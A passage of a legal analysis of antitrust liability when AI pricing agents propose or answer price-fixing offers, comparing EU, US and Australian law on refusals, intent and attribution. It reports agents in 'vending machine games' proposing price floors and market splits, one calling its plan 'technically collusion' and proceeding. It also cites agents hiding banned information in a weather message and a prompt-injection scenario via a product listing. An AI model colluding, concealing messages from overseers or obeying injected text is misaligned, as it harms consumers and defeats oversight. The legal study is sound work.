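An authority cannot rely on *Eturas* when the recipient firmly refuses. Like section 1, Article 101 does not mention attempts. If the only rival to receive the floor email clearly refuses and keeps its price at $1.51, there is no concerted practice between them, so the sender probably has not broken Article 101. The FTC could still pursue the same email under section 5.

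### Public statements and earnings calls

By default, public price announcements are legally safer in Europe than private messages. In *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), usually known as *Woodpulp*, the European Court of Justice held that price announcements from producers to users are not in themselves a concerted practice.

The European Commission has challenged announcements that were of little use to customers. Container shipping lines used to announce, a few weeks ahead, that rates would rise by a certain number of dollars per container, without giving the full price or treating the announcement as binding. The Commission was concerned that the lines were using these announcements to test one another's intentions. In 2016, fourteen lines offered commitments, without admitting a violation, and the Commission made them binding. The lines agreed to stop announcing increases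 without full prices. Customers could plan around any future prices the lines did publish, because those prices had to include the main charges, appear no more than 31 days before they took effect, and bind the lines as maximums.

The Commission has screened "hundreds of thousands" of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for such signals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*. Ashurst's *General Court* explains that the Commission relied largely on statements in these calls to justify surprise inspections of tyre makers. Michelin challenged the decision to inspect it.

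The EU's General Court ruled mostly for the Commission and against Michelin on 9 July 2025. According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking* (2025), some statements that discouraged price cuts had coincided with falling input costs, and the judges thought they were plausibly price signals. Michelin had said the statements merely reflected inflation and its position as a premium brand. But the Commission had too little evidence for the period before 16 January 2019, so it cannot use anything it seized that relates to that period, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025).

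The judges decided only whether the Commission had good enough reason to inspect, which requires much less evidence than proving a cartel. But an authority that can screen that many calls could also screen shop pages and product descriptions, where an agent's public notice would appear.

### What UK regulators have written about agents

*AI and collusion*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 4 March 2026, warns that agents could in theory learn to coordinate prices without being told to. It also cites an experiment in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Neither an agent that refuses to discuss prices nor a person skimming the mailbox would catch a message like that.

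The CMA advises businesses that use language models for pricing to consider testing them with differently worded prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. It offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, including algorithmic ones. It can also open a market investigation and remedy coordination without proving an agreement or a concerted practice, which would be useful against agents that match prices without communicating.

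That article covers tacit coordination and hidden messages more than plain offers to fix prices, the kind of message the agents in the vending machine games sent. A longer CMA paper soon followed and named "agentic collusion" as a risk, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. *AI and consumer markets*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on a paper that involved four UK regulators, lists agents "autonomously exchanging pricing signals" among the conduct under scrutiny. That description is closer to the floor email and the hint email.

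### Attempting to induce a cartel in Australia

Australian law specifically covers failed offers to collude. A court can penalise anyone who has attempted to induce another person to break the cartel ban, "whether by threats or promises or otherwise". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) must prove that the sender intended to bring about an agreement or understanding and took a step towards it that went beyond preparation. The sender need not have expected success or worked out the exact terms. Persuasion without a promise or threat can be enough.

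The ACCC lost one such case, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Australian Egg Corporation Limited* (Federal Court of Australia, 2017), because it could not prove the intention. The Egg Corporation, an industry body, was worried about a glut of eggs, and its newsletters had urged farmers to cull older hens two to four weeks early. In January 2012 it invited the 25 largest producers to a "crisis" meeting in Sydney. There, its managing director, James Kellaway, put moral pressure on the producers that had grown faster than average, and his slides referred to an independent auditor who would report on hen numbers.

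The trial judge accepted that Kellaway and the others wanted farmers to reduce the supply of eggs, but was not persuaded that they wanted this done under an agreement with obligations on each side. Even the auditor could have an innocent explanation, because the reports might only show farmers whether others were heeding the warnings. The appeal judges agreed, and added that a trade association may encourage its members to think about their own profits and output. Zelko Lendich, a director of an egg producer, had admitted a contravention and had to pay A$120,000, according to the ACCC's *Federal Court orders Zelko Lendich to pay $120,000 penalty*.

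The ACCC did much better against BlueScope, the only Australian maker of flat steel. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *BlueScope Steel Limited v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2025), the company had been losing sales in an oversupplied market when Jason Ellis became general manager of sales and marketing for one of its divisions in September 2013. Ellis promoted BlueScope's price lists to distributors as a floor for their own prices. BlueScope supplied these distributors and also competed with them through its subsidiaries. The judges found nine attempts to induce a price-fixing understanding, involving seven distributors, an import business and a Taiwanese steel mill. BlueScope warned the import business that it would file anti-dumping complaints if import prices did not rise.

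No understanding came of this, and the ACCC did not allege one, as Sprintlaw notes. BlueScope argued that it had never asked anyone for a commitment on prices, but in August 2025 the appeal judges held that the ACCC did not have to prove it had. The trial judge had considered it critical that the proposals were "capable of assent", meaning that a recipient could have accepted them. BlueScope had to pay A$57.5 million, which the ACCC described at the time as the highest penalty for a breach of Australian competition law. Ellis's penalty was A$500,000, according to the ACCC.

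Kellaway and Ellis both wanted other businesses to act in the same way. But Kellaway's organisation sold no eggs, and the judge accepted that he might have wanted each farmer to act in its own interest. BlueScope competed with some of the steel sellers it approached, and its lists gave them a specific price to converge on. A drinks seller that emails a rival to propose $2.15 is much closer to BlueScope.

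In one of the nine attempts, BlueScope offered the distributor OneSteel no promise or reward, but told it that other distributors were hearing the same proposal. The trial judge held that this was an inducement, since OneSteel could expect others to raise their prices too. The ruling is especially relevant to an agent with many contacts, because an agent that writes "I've sent this to all five machines on the street" gives each recipient the same reason to join.

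A single private offer can also break the law. In a case about a tender at the National Gallery of Australia, Timothy Davis of Delta Building Automation offered a competitor money. The competitor rejected it, as Sprintlaw explains, but Delta had to pay A$1.5 million and Davis A$120,000. The appeal judges wrote that Davis had "crossed the Rubicon and burnt his boats" (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025).

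### If only the agent reads the email

If a company's agent handles all its mail, the agent may open the floor email without any person ever seeing it. Under *Eturas*, the company's liability could then depend on whether the company knew about the message.

The company could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that no human opened the email, since the travel agencies were allowed to show that they had not opened the notice. If a court accepted this, however, any company could avoid the presumption by letting software handle its email. The European Court of Justice has also held that national rules of evidence must not make competition law excessively difficult to enforce.

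The stronger reason to count the agent's reading as knowledge comes from *Anic*. Knowledge matters because a firm that has learned a rival's plans will presumably use them when it sets its own prices. An agent that both reads the mail and sets the prices can do this by itself. The resulting price is no more independent because the owner was asleep. (Whether the agent's reply also counts as the company's act is a question of attribution.)

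The case is harder if one program reads the email and another sets the price. A customer service agent might read the email while a simple repricer sets the price, seeing only the prices in rivals' listings. The company should then be able to prove from its records that the information never reached the repricer. But the same records would show exactly when the agent opened the email, so a company with an agent will rarely be able to say, as some of the travel agencies did, that nobody read it.

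### What counts as a refusal

An agent that decides against an offer and doesn't reply has not publicly distanced itself, because the sender can't know what it decided. To count as distancing, Opus 4.8's reasoning against colluding with George would need to appear in an email to him. A private note might still help as evidence that the agent didn't collude, but a court could reasonably give it little weight if the price then went up.

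The objection has to be clear. "We set our own prices and will not discuss them with competitors" should be enough. "Thanks, we'll think about it" leaves the proposal open, and a model trained to be polite might easily write it.

An agent can also disclose too much when it refuses. If it replies, "No, we're staying at $1.80 until the end of June", it rejects the proposal but tells a competitor its future price. Under *T-Mobile*, that disclosure could itself cause legal trouble, so the safest reply contains no price.

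If the offer went to several sellers and the agent can see their addresses, the agent should send its objection to all of them. If it can't see the addresses, *Eturas* suggests that objecting to the sender could be enough. The agent should also pass the message to a person the same day, because someone must decide whether to report it and delay can be expensive. The Lithuanian agency that reported the discount cap avoided a fine.

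### Refusing, then matching the price

An agent might send an adequate refusal on Friday and still charge $2.15 on Monday. In the EU, that price would undermine the refusal. The travel agencies could use their prices as evidence that they had ignored the cap, and an authority could equally use the agent's price as evidence that the refusal was not genuine.

The company would reply that the agent only matched a publicly displayed price, which any firm may do. Timing could settle whether that is true. The displayed price explains the change if the rival posted $2.15 at nine and the agent matched it at noon. But if both machines changed at nine, the agent cannot have copied the rival's price, and the email is the most likely explanation.

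The exact price is less informative, because a seller that fears a price war might match $2.15 without any understanding.

The recipient has a better defence in Australia than in Europe. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v J Hutchinson Pty Ltd* (2025), a company had given in to a union's threat of industrial action. The High Court of Australia held that someone who does what another party demands, without expressly or tacitly communicating a commitment to do it, has not arrived at an understanding. The case was about boycotts, but Mallesons' *Do we have an understanding* suggests that the reasoning may extend to cartels. If it does, an agent that says no and then matches the price has probably not reached an understanding, since it communicated the opposite of a commitment. The sender would still be liable for the attempt. *The uncomfortable legal precedent behind Australia's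 BlueScope antitrust ruling* (Sinha and Panichi, 2025) suggests that the courts may not have fully resolved how the Hutchinson and BlueScope decisions fit together.

US law falls somewhere between the two. Parallel pricing alone does not prove an agreement under section 1, but it can when it follows an invitation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded, among other things, that they set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another, but the Supreme Court held it was enough that they knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it.

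A seller that reads the floor email, says nothing and moves to $2.15 is also at some risk in the United States. The main difference is that a US plaintiff must persuade a court that the price rise was not simply an independent decision, while in the EU a company that knew of the plan may have to rebut a presumption that it took part. A written refusal would make the US plaintiff's case much harder to prove. An acceptance can be very short. Wilson Sonsini report that one text message in a US case about the prices paid to fishermen read, "I am matching your prices". An executive pleaded guilty to price fixing in that case.

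### The four test messages

| Message | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Floor email | Probably a concerted practice if the rival reads it, does not object and stays in the market | Probably an attempt, even if the rival refuses |
| Hint email | Much the same as the floor email | Possibly an attempt, depending on proof of intention |
| Public notice | The price alone is probably lawful; the condition could prompt an investigation | Possibly an attempt, because of the condition |
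| Silent price rise | Lawful | Lawful |

The sender of the hint email is in a much weaker position under EU law than under US law. It can tell the FTC that it never asked for anything, but under *T-Mobile* no request is necessary, because revealing the price and the date can be enough. In Australia, the sender could argue that it was only passing on a decision it had already made. Ellis lost with a similar argument about what he had told distributors, but he had promoted his price lists over several months. A single email with a complaint about a price war and a date is weaker evidence of what its sender wanted.

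Under *Woodpulp*, a seller can safely tell its customers that drinks will cost $2.15 from Monday. Adding "as long as others do" is riskier, because a rival could accept that condition by matching the price. An EU authority would still have to show that a rival had done something in response, while an Australian one would only have to show that the seller had published the condition in order to bring about an understanding.

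These rules apply to very small businesses too. For more than 25 years, two kiosks at Himmelbjerget, a Danish beauty spot, had an arrangement that one would sell only food and drink and the other only souvenirs. Opus 5 proposed the same kind of split in the vending machine games. In July 2025 the Danish competition authority fined the hotel that ran the food kiosk 250,000 kroner, about $39,000, according to Wilson Sonsini. The owner of the souvenir kiosk received full immunity under the leniency rules.

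## Does the law require intent, and whose?

US prosecutors have to prove intent to convict anyone of price fixing, attempted monopolisation or wire fraud, but the FTC can often act without proving it. A company whose agent proposes a cartel while nobody is watching therefore faces a greater risk from an FTC order than from a criminal trial. That could change if courts counted an agent's plans and written reasons as intent, as some legal scholars recommend.

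### What each law requires

The leading case on intent in price fixing involved makers of gypsum board, a building material, who had been checking with one another what price each was offering to particular customers. They said they did this to comply with another statute, which restricts discounts to favoured customers but lets a seller match a competitor's lower offer. The trial judge told the jury that if these exchanges had raised or stabilised prices, the law presumed that the companies intended that result, and the jury convicted them.

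In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that intent is part of a criminal antitrust offense, so the government has to prove it. A jury may infer intent from an effect on prices, but a judge can't tell the jury that it must, as the trial judge had done.

To decide what kind of intent was necessary, the Court turned to the Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law that lists four states of mind. A person acts with purpose if she wants the result, and with knowledge if she is practically certain that it will follow. She is reckless if she consciously ignores a serious and unjustified risk, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The Court said that recklessness and negligence "have no place" in judging the business decisions that antitrust law covers. If the conduct harmed competition,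 it is enough that the defendant knew it probably would. The Court left open the possibility of convicting a defendant whose purpose was to harm competition, even if no harm followed.

That helps the owner of a drinks machine who gives an agent an email account and a profit goal, then leaves it unsupervised. She may be careless to ignore the chance that the agent will write to a rival, or even reckless if she has read about the vending machine games, but neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough to convict her of price fixing.

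Prosecutors seldom have trouble proving intent when people make the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of The Offense*, part of an archived manual on antitrust cases, requires proof that a defendant joined the conspiracy knowingly, not by accident or mistake. It also says that proof of a price-fixing agreement is customarily enough to show that the defendants intended to do what they agreed to do, because a person who agrees to fix prices knows what she is agreeing to. If two unsupervised agents make the agreement, proof that it exists is not evidence of what either owner knew.

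Attempted monopolisation requires a more specific intent, which is to gain the monopoly itself. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a jury awarded damages to a couple whose business had failed after a manufacturer stopped supplying them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the judge had let the jury infer intent and a dangerous probability of success from unfair conduct alone, without any proof about the market. An owner who tells an agent to maximise its bank balance has shown only that she wants to make money, not that she intends to gain a monopoly.

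Wire fraud requires an intent to cheat someone. Australia's ban on attempting to induce a cartel also depends on what the sender intended, which is why the ACCC lost the egg case.

Civil cases are easier to prove because they do not always require proof of intent. A footnote in *Gypsum* preserved the general rule that a civil violation needs either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. A customer who overpaid because two agents fixed prices would therefore not have to prove that anyone intended the overcharge, though she would still need to prove an agreement. Under section 5, the FTC can show the lack of a legitimate business reason instead of proving intent, an alternative that *Ethyl* accepted.

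The European Court of Justice said in *T-Mobile* that the parties' intention is not essential to a breach of Article 101. To impose a fine under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can therefore fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for carelessness that would not be enough for a conviction in the US.

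| Law | State of mind | Could it apply if no person knew of the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, criminal | Knowingly joining an agreement, and knowing its probable effects | Only if the agent's knowledge counts as the company's |
| Section 2, attempt | Specific intent to monopolise | Only if the agent's intent counts as the company's |
| Wire fraud | Intent to cheat | Only if the agent's intent counts as the company's |
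| Section 1, civil | An agreement with an unlawful purpose or effect | Yes, if two agents can make an agreement |
| Section 5 | Anticompetitive purpose, or no legitimate reason for the message | Yes, for the floor email |
| Article 101, infringement | Knowing cooperation, but no intent to harm competition | Yes, if the agent's reading of a message counts as knowledge |
| Article 101, fine | Intention or negligence | Yes, if the company was negligent |

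Contract law suggests that two agents can make an agreement. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. If an agent can commit its owner to buying two hundred bottles of cola, it would be odd to hold that it cannot agree with a rival to sell them at $2.15. This isn't conclusive, because contract law enforces such deals partly to protect people who rely on them, and no court would protect a cartel member who relied on a rival's promise. But section 1 does use the word "contract" in describing what it forbids.

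### Judging the people who take the risk

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape liability by using a program. To prevent this, they propose two methods that courts already use for people and companies whose intentions are hard to know. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose.

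They argue that the usual reason for requiring proof of what someone actually thought is to protect human liberty. If speakers risked prison for threats they did not know they were making, people might stop saying harmless things. Today's programs have no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution does not silence them. And no one should be able to lower the standard of care she owes by replacing an employee with software.

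On this view, a court deciding a case about the floor email would ask what the owner did, and would not have to work out what the agent meant. Published tests had already shown agents proposing price floors. An owner can tell an agent in one line not to discuss prices with competitors, and can have software hold any email addressed to a rival. An owner who took no precautions would struggle to show that this was reasonable, but one who took them all would have a good defence if the agent hid its proposal in a message about the weather.

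*Gypsum* is the obstacle to applying Ayres and Balkin's proposal in criminal cases. The presumption they propose is close to the one the trial judge gave the jury in that case, and their standard of reasonable care is a negligence standard, which the Court ruled out. Congress would have to amend the statute, or the Court would have to overrule *Gypsum*.

They could reply that the Court feared executives would avoid useful practices close to the legal line, such as some exchanges of price information, which can make a market more competitive. A private email proposing a minimum price is not close to that line. But the company would still be the one convicted, and it might stop using agents for pricing altogether, including agents that would have charged less.

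Their approach fits civil law much better. The European Commission already fines companies for negligence, and an FTC order against a careless company would only govern its future conduct.

### Treating an agent's plans as intent

Other scholars are willing to use the word "intent". O'Keefe et al. (2025) write in *Law-Following AI* that an intention is arguably, in large part, a plan or disposition to further a goal and avoid frustrating it. Software can have such a plan or disposition without being conscious. They would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by arguing that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

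They suggest that a court could infer an agent's state of mind from its instructions, how its developer trained it, what information it received and what it wrote while deciding. Researchers may eventually be able to examine the calculations inside the model too. Jurors would weigh all this evidence together, much as they do with a human defendant, whose mind they can't see either.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) adds that legal intent has never simply meant what goes on in someone's head. In a 1954 case, a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the deal because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to take him seriously. A rival that receives the floor email is in much the same position as that buyer, because it can judge the offer only by what the email says.

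The researchers also tested whether agents show the behaviour that courts treat as evidence of purpose. In the first experiment, an agent had to build web software while the researchers caused missing files, permission errors and other failures. Across fifty trials, the agent often changed its method but never its goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They reached a deal every time and invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

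These results are better evidence of persistence than of guilty intent. The researchers had supplied the goals, and an agent that keeps trying to build a program or get a good price has not chosen to do anything illegal. The vending machine games are stronger evidence of intent, because nobody had asked Opus 4.8 to police a price agreement.

Sethi denies that pricing software has intent, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces fluent Chinese without understanding it. Gervais and Nay think Sethi's objection makes little difference in law. Companies don't have minds of their own either, yet courts convict them by imputing their employees' knowledge and intent to them.

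The comparison with companies has a weakness, however. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. When a court finds that a company intended to fix prices, it normally means that somebody at the company did, but an AI agent may have no human officeholder.

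Gervais and Nay would not convict anyone on an agent's intent alone. They think punishment makes sense only for something people can meaningfully blame, and that AI systems do not qualify. They would ask whether the people who deployed the agent consciously ignored a serious risk. That is recklessness, which could work as a standard for many crimes but is one of the two states of mind that *Gypsum* excluded for price fixing.

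### No human mind, no crime

The case for requiring that a human had a guilty mind is strong when the penalty is prison. The Court in *Gypsum* called intent "an indispensable element" of most crimes. Congress can create crimes that need no intent, but courts don't assume it has done so just because a statute doesn't mention intent. When it is unclear what a criminal statute covers, courts also read it in the defendant's favour.

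The owner asleep at home has not chosen to do anything wrong. She asked for a profit, which is legal, and did not know that the agent would seek it by writing to a competitor. Convicting her would punish her for a plan that software made without her. If acquitting her leaves harmful conduct unpunished, the legislature should define a new offence in advance, so that owners can find out what they must do to avoid committing it.

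Several scholars see such a gap for pricing algorithms. Sethi quotes Michal Gal, who argues that an agreement requires intent and that algorithms can't have any. Gal would count the intent of a programmer who used an algorithm to create coordination, or of a user who chose such an algorithm, but the sleeping owner had no such plan. Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke write that, without evidence of an agreement or intent, prosecutors have "few, if any, tools" against algorithms that learn to collude.

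Those scholars were mainly concerned with software that sets prices and sends no messages. A language model agent that emails a proposal leaves much better evidence of what happened. In a civil case, a customer may need only the agent's reply to a rival to prove an agreement. But a prosecutor could have many such emails and still have no person who meant to send them.

Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could fill the gap with an endangerment offence, which would punish a company for creating an unjustifiable risk by deploying a poorly controlled system, even if no harm resulted. They warn that a broad offence of this kind could discourage useful innovation. They would leave many cases to regulators and civil courts. An equivalent offence for cartels might cover anyone who lets an agent both set prices and contact competitors without reasonable safeguards. O'Keefe et al. raise the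 possibility of a separate criminal code for AI agents, with no mental elements or only objective ones.

The argument is much weaker against an FTC order, which involves no prison sentence and no accusation of intent to harm. If the company could avoid even an FTC order, a manager who would not dare to propose a price floor herself could deploy an agent and hope it proposed one. Her hope might amount to purpose, but a prosecutor would have little chance of proving it.

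### Could existing law do without intent or agreement?

Some scholars would rather extend existing law than wait for legislators. Sethi lists Aneesa Mazumdar, who wrote about reviving section 5 in the *Columbia Law Review*, among those who think the section can fill gaps left by the Sherman Act. Section 5 already applies to an explicit offer such as the floor email, but the *Ethyl* test makes it harder to use against prices that rise without any message. Schwartz concludes that simple programs that copy a rival's price can fall outside even section 5 if nobody intended them to collude. Sethi objects that relying on section 5 alone would leave customers unable to sue.

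Sethi would widen the meaning of "agreement" instead. He proposes that courts recognise a *tacit agreement* whenever firms coordinate through some inefficient mechanism that a court could practicably order them to avoid. A pricing algorithm that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones would qualify, even if nobody at either firm had wanted to collude. To identify one, a court could run the algorithm in a simulated market and watch how it responds to a rival's price changes. (With a language model agent, the court would also have to consider whether the agent had recognised the test.)

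He finds support in cases where courts treated intent as evidence of a practice's likely effects, not as a requirement. Good motives do not excuse an agreement that harms competition, nor does malice alone make harmless conduct illegal. Holding firms liable for unintended collusion by their software would also encourage them to audit the software, much as liability for employees encourages compliance programmes.

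Ogilvie-Thompson's *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* also looks for an answer within the Sherman and FTC Acts. It focuses on companies that each develop their own algorithm to maximise profit while protecting market share. It cites the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that such algorithms tend to set prices above the competitive level even when collusive strategies are excluded. That is a good reason to worry about high prices, but it makes them harder to attribute to an agreement, because it is unclear what the firms would have agreed to if prices rise without any collusive strategy.

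Courts have not been moving toward a wider definition of "agreement". In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court ruling on hotel pricing software, which found no agreement. A wider definition could also affect criminal cases, because section 1 uses the same words for the civil violation and the felony. Sethi's precedents on intent are largely civil, and *Gypsum* would still require proof of intent in a criminal case. A court that widened "agreement" to help overcharged customers would be relying on that separate requirement to keep careless owners out of prison.

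Even Sethi's tacit agreement would not cover an unanswered floor email, because it still requires firms to coordinate.

### An agent that called its plan "technically collusion"

In the vending machine games, Fable 5 wrote about one proposal, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant." Another time it reasoned that working with a rival "would improve our margins, though it's technically collusion." Andon Labs reports that it went ahead both times. If a sales manager had written either sentence shortly before emailing a competitor, and the competitor had agreed, a jury would need little other evidence to convict him.

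The words about margins would be more useful to a prosecutor than the words about collusion. Under *Gypsum*, the defendant has to know the probable effects of its conduct, and the Court thought that also requiring a conscious desire to break the law would be excessive. An agent that predicts better margins from a price agreement has predicted the agreement's main effect, so it matters little that "technically" might express doubt about whether the rules applied.

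The same text would be weaker evidence of attempted monopolisation, since a seller can want better margins without wanting to control a market. A different Fable 5 plan would be stronger evidence. The plan was to become a competitor's wholesaler and lock that competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", so that Fable 5 could dictate the competitor's prices.

An agent's written reasoning would help the FTC most when the message is ambiguous. The FTC doesn't need to know why an agent sent the floor email, but a note in which the agent called the hint email "technically collusion" could decide the case.

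All this assumes that the agent's state of mind counts. Ayres and Balkin could use the agent's written reasoning without that assumption, as evidence of whether its owner acted reasonably. A company can easily set software to search an agent's reasoning for the word "collusion" and hold the next email until a person has read it. The more plainly agents describe what they are doing, the less reasonable it is to skip this check. For those who require a guilty human, though, the agent's reasoning isn't evidence of what any person knew until someone reads it.

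A model's written reasoning does not always fully record why it acted, so O'Keefe et al. advise caution about treating an agent as innocent because its reasoning contains nothing incriminating. A company that offers such reasoning in its defence should expect a court to look at the emails and prices too.

### Did the company know?

A company can't have known about model reasoning it had no way to read. Some developers show their customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a summary might reduce "technically collusion" to "considered pricing options". If the full text was on the company's own computers, it is harder for the company to argue that it didn't know.

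O'Keefe et al. cite a rule from a 1952 New Jersey case that a corporation has notice of the contents of its own records, and suggest by analogy that an AI system might "know" what appears repeatedly in its training data. The rule applies more naturally to an agent's log, which is an ordinary company record. But a court can find that a company had notice simply because it should have checked its records. Such notice could help show negligence, and so support an EU fine, but it falls short of the actual knowledge that *Gypsum* requires.

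Prosecutors might do better with wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes that it isn't. Gervais and Nay argue that courts may infer guilt when someone deliberately declines to investigate how an opaque system behaves, even though tests and audits are available. Because wilful blindness counts as knowledge rather than recklessness, it could satisfy *Gypsum*.

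Failing to read the log isn't in itself wilful blindness. An agent writes far more than its owner could read, and an owner who skips the log may suspect nothing. It would be wilful blindness if both machines had moved to $2.15 on the same night and the owner, having guessed why, switched off the logging to avoid confirming it.

If the law treated a company as knowing everything in its agent's logs, companies would have a reason to log less. Regulators would then lose the evidence that makes an agent's offer to collude easier to prove than one made by phone. A negligence standard avoids some of this problem, because a company that deletes its logs can't easily claim that it was supervising its agent carefully.

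If someone at the company does read the log, the case becomes much more familiar. Suppose the rival accepted on Monday and the owner finds the exchange on Thursday. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a person can join a conspiracy she did not start, but knowing about it is not enough on its own. If she leaves the price at $2.15 because she likes the extra money, she has arguably joined the agreement her agent made. She is in a far better position if she tells the rival that day that there is no deal and goes back to setting her own price.

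## Is the company that deploys the agent liable for its messages?

A company that deploys an agent is probably liable for what the agent writes to a rival, at least in a civil case or one that the FTC brings. US courts have long held companies liable when employees disobeyed orders and broke competition law, and tribunals in Canada and Germany have refused to treat a chatbot as separate from the business that runs it. No court appears to have ruled on an agent that proposed a cartel, so the answer depends on how far the law treats software like an employee. A criminal conviction is much less certain, because prosecutors also have to prove intent.

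A company can only send an email through a person or a machine, so there must be a legal reason to treat the email as the company's. Lawyers call this attribution.

### Employees who disobey orders

Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, once formed an association to attract conventions to the city. It asked suppliers to contribute 1% of what they sold to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from any supplier that did not pay. At a hotel owned by Western International, the manager and his assistant twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The purchasing agent threatened a supplier anyway, because he was angry with its representative.

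The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), which is named after another defendant, that the company was still guilty under section 1. A company is liable for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even if it told them not to. The trial judge had defined that scope as acts on the company's behalf in the agent's general line of business, including anything outsiders could reasonably assume the agent had authority to do. The purchasing agent chose all the hotel's suppliers, so his threat fell within that scope. It made no difference that the jury had acquitted the hotel's manager. An employee's rank doesn't matter either, as the Third Circuit had explained in *United States v. Armour & Co* (1948), a case about a salesman.

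The judges' main reason applies well to the vending machine games. They called antitrust violations "a likely consequence of the pressure to maximize profits" and thought that employees under such pressure were unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law seriously. They also observed that the company keeps the profits and that convicting individual employees does little to deter the next violation, which is even more true of punishing software.

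The Ninth Circuit also relied on its view that most Sherman Act offences did not require specific intent, which made it easier to hold a company responsible for its agents. Six years later, however, *Gypsum* made intent an element of criminal price fixing. A prosecutor must therefore attribute intent to the company as well as an act, which is simple when an employee had that intent and much harder when only software was involved.

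### Apparent authority

A company can also be liable because outsiders had good reason to think that someone spoke for it. The leading antitrust case arose from competition to sell a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when a newer firm, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it in early 1971.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, also helped run the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit body. He and the committee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter to the society asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the code. Hardin then wrote the reply himself, in effect calling the device unsafe. The reply went out on the society's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying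 Hydrolevel's device. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything it owned for salvage, except its right to sue.

The society had gained nothing from this and did not know what James had done. The U.S. Supreme Court held it liable anyway in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), because the men had acted with apparent authority. The society had put them in positions where its reputation backed their statements.

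The society had argued that it should be liable only if it ratified the conduct, meaning approved it afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this rule would encourage organisations to supervise their agents as little as possible, since they could escape liability by staying ignorant. The same objection applies to a drinks company that never opens its agent's mailbox.

The Court also refused to require proof that the men had meant to benefit the society. Under that rule, a customer suing over a price floor would not have to prove that a software agent was trying to benefit its owner.

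Apparent authority fits the floor email fairly well, because the rival receives it from the company's own address and can see that whoever wrote it also controls the price on the machine. It applies less well to the people who buy the drinks. They never see the email or rely on anyone's authority, whereas Hydrolevel lost customers who trusted the society's name. A company could use that difference in its defence, but the rule in *Hilton* would still cover the email, since that rule does not require reliance.

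These rules can seem harsh on a company that did nothing wrong. The dissenting judges in *Hydrolevel* doubted that a body like the society could prevent such abuses, but the majority answered that the society had already changed its procedures because of the lawsuit. A company that deploys an agent usually can't retrain the model or inspect its internal workings, but it decides whether the agent can email competitors.

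### Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

The word "agent" causes confusion here. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Software developers use it for a program that pursues a goal, whether or not the program has legal status.

On one view, a language model agent can never be a legal agent. The law firm Cripps reasons that an AI system has no legal identity, so it is better thought of as an instrument through which its user acts. The floor email is then the company's own act, just as a letter printed by the company would be.

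*AI and Liability* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. If a human agent signs a contract in a company's name, the contract binds the company, and the essay argues that the same should be true when the agent is software.

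Under both views, the company is responsible when an ordinary pricing agent sends the floor email. The two views lead to different results in more unusual cases.

Suppose a chatbot whose only job is to answer refund requests finds a rival's address and proposes a price of $2.15. Under agency rules, the company could argue that this was outside the chatbot's general line of work, and that no rival would expect a refund assistant to have authority over prices. If the law treats the chatbot as a tool, the company can't make that argument, because a tool doesn't have a line of work.

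The positions may reverse if an outsider interferes. A rival could hide text in its product listing that causes the company's agent to send the floor email. On the tool view, the company could say somebody else used its equipment, much as a thief might use its phone. Agency rules would help the company less, because an employee who is tricked while doing his job is still doing his job.

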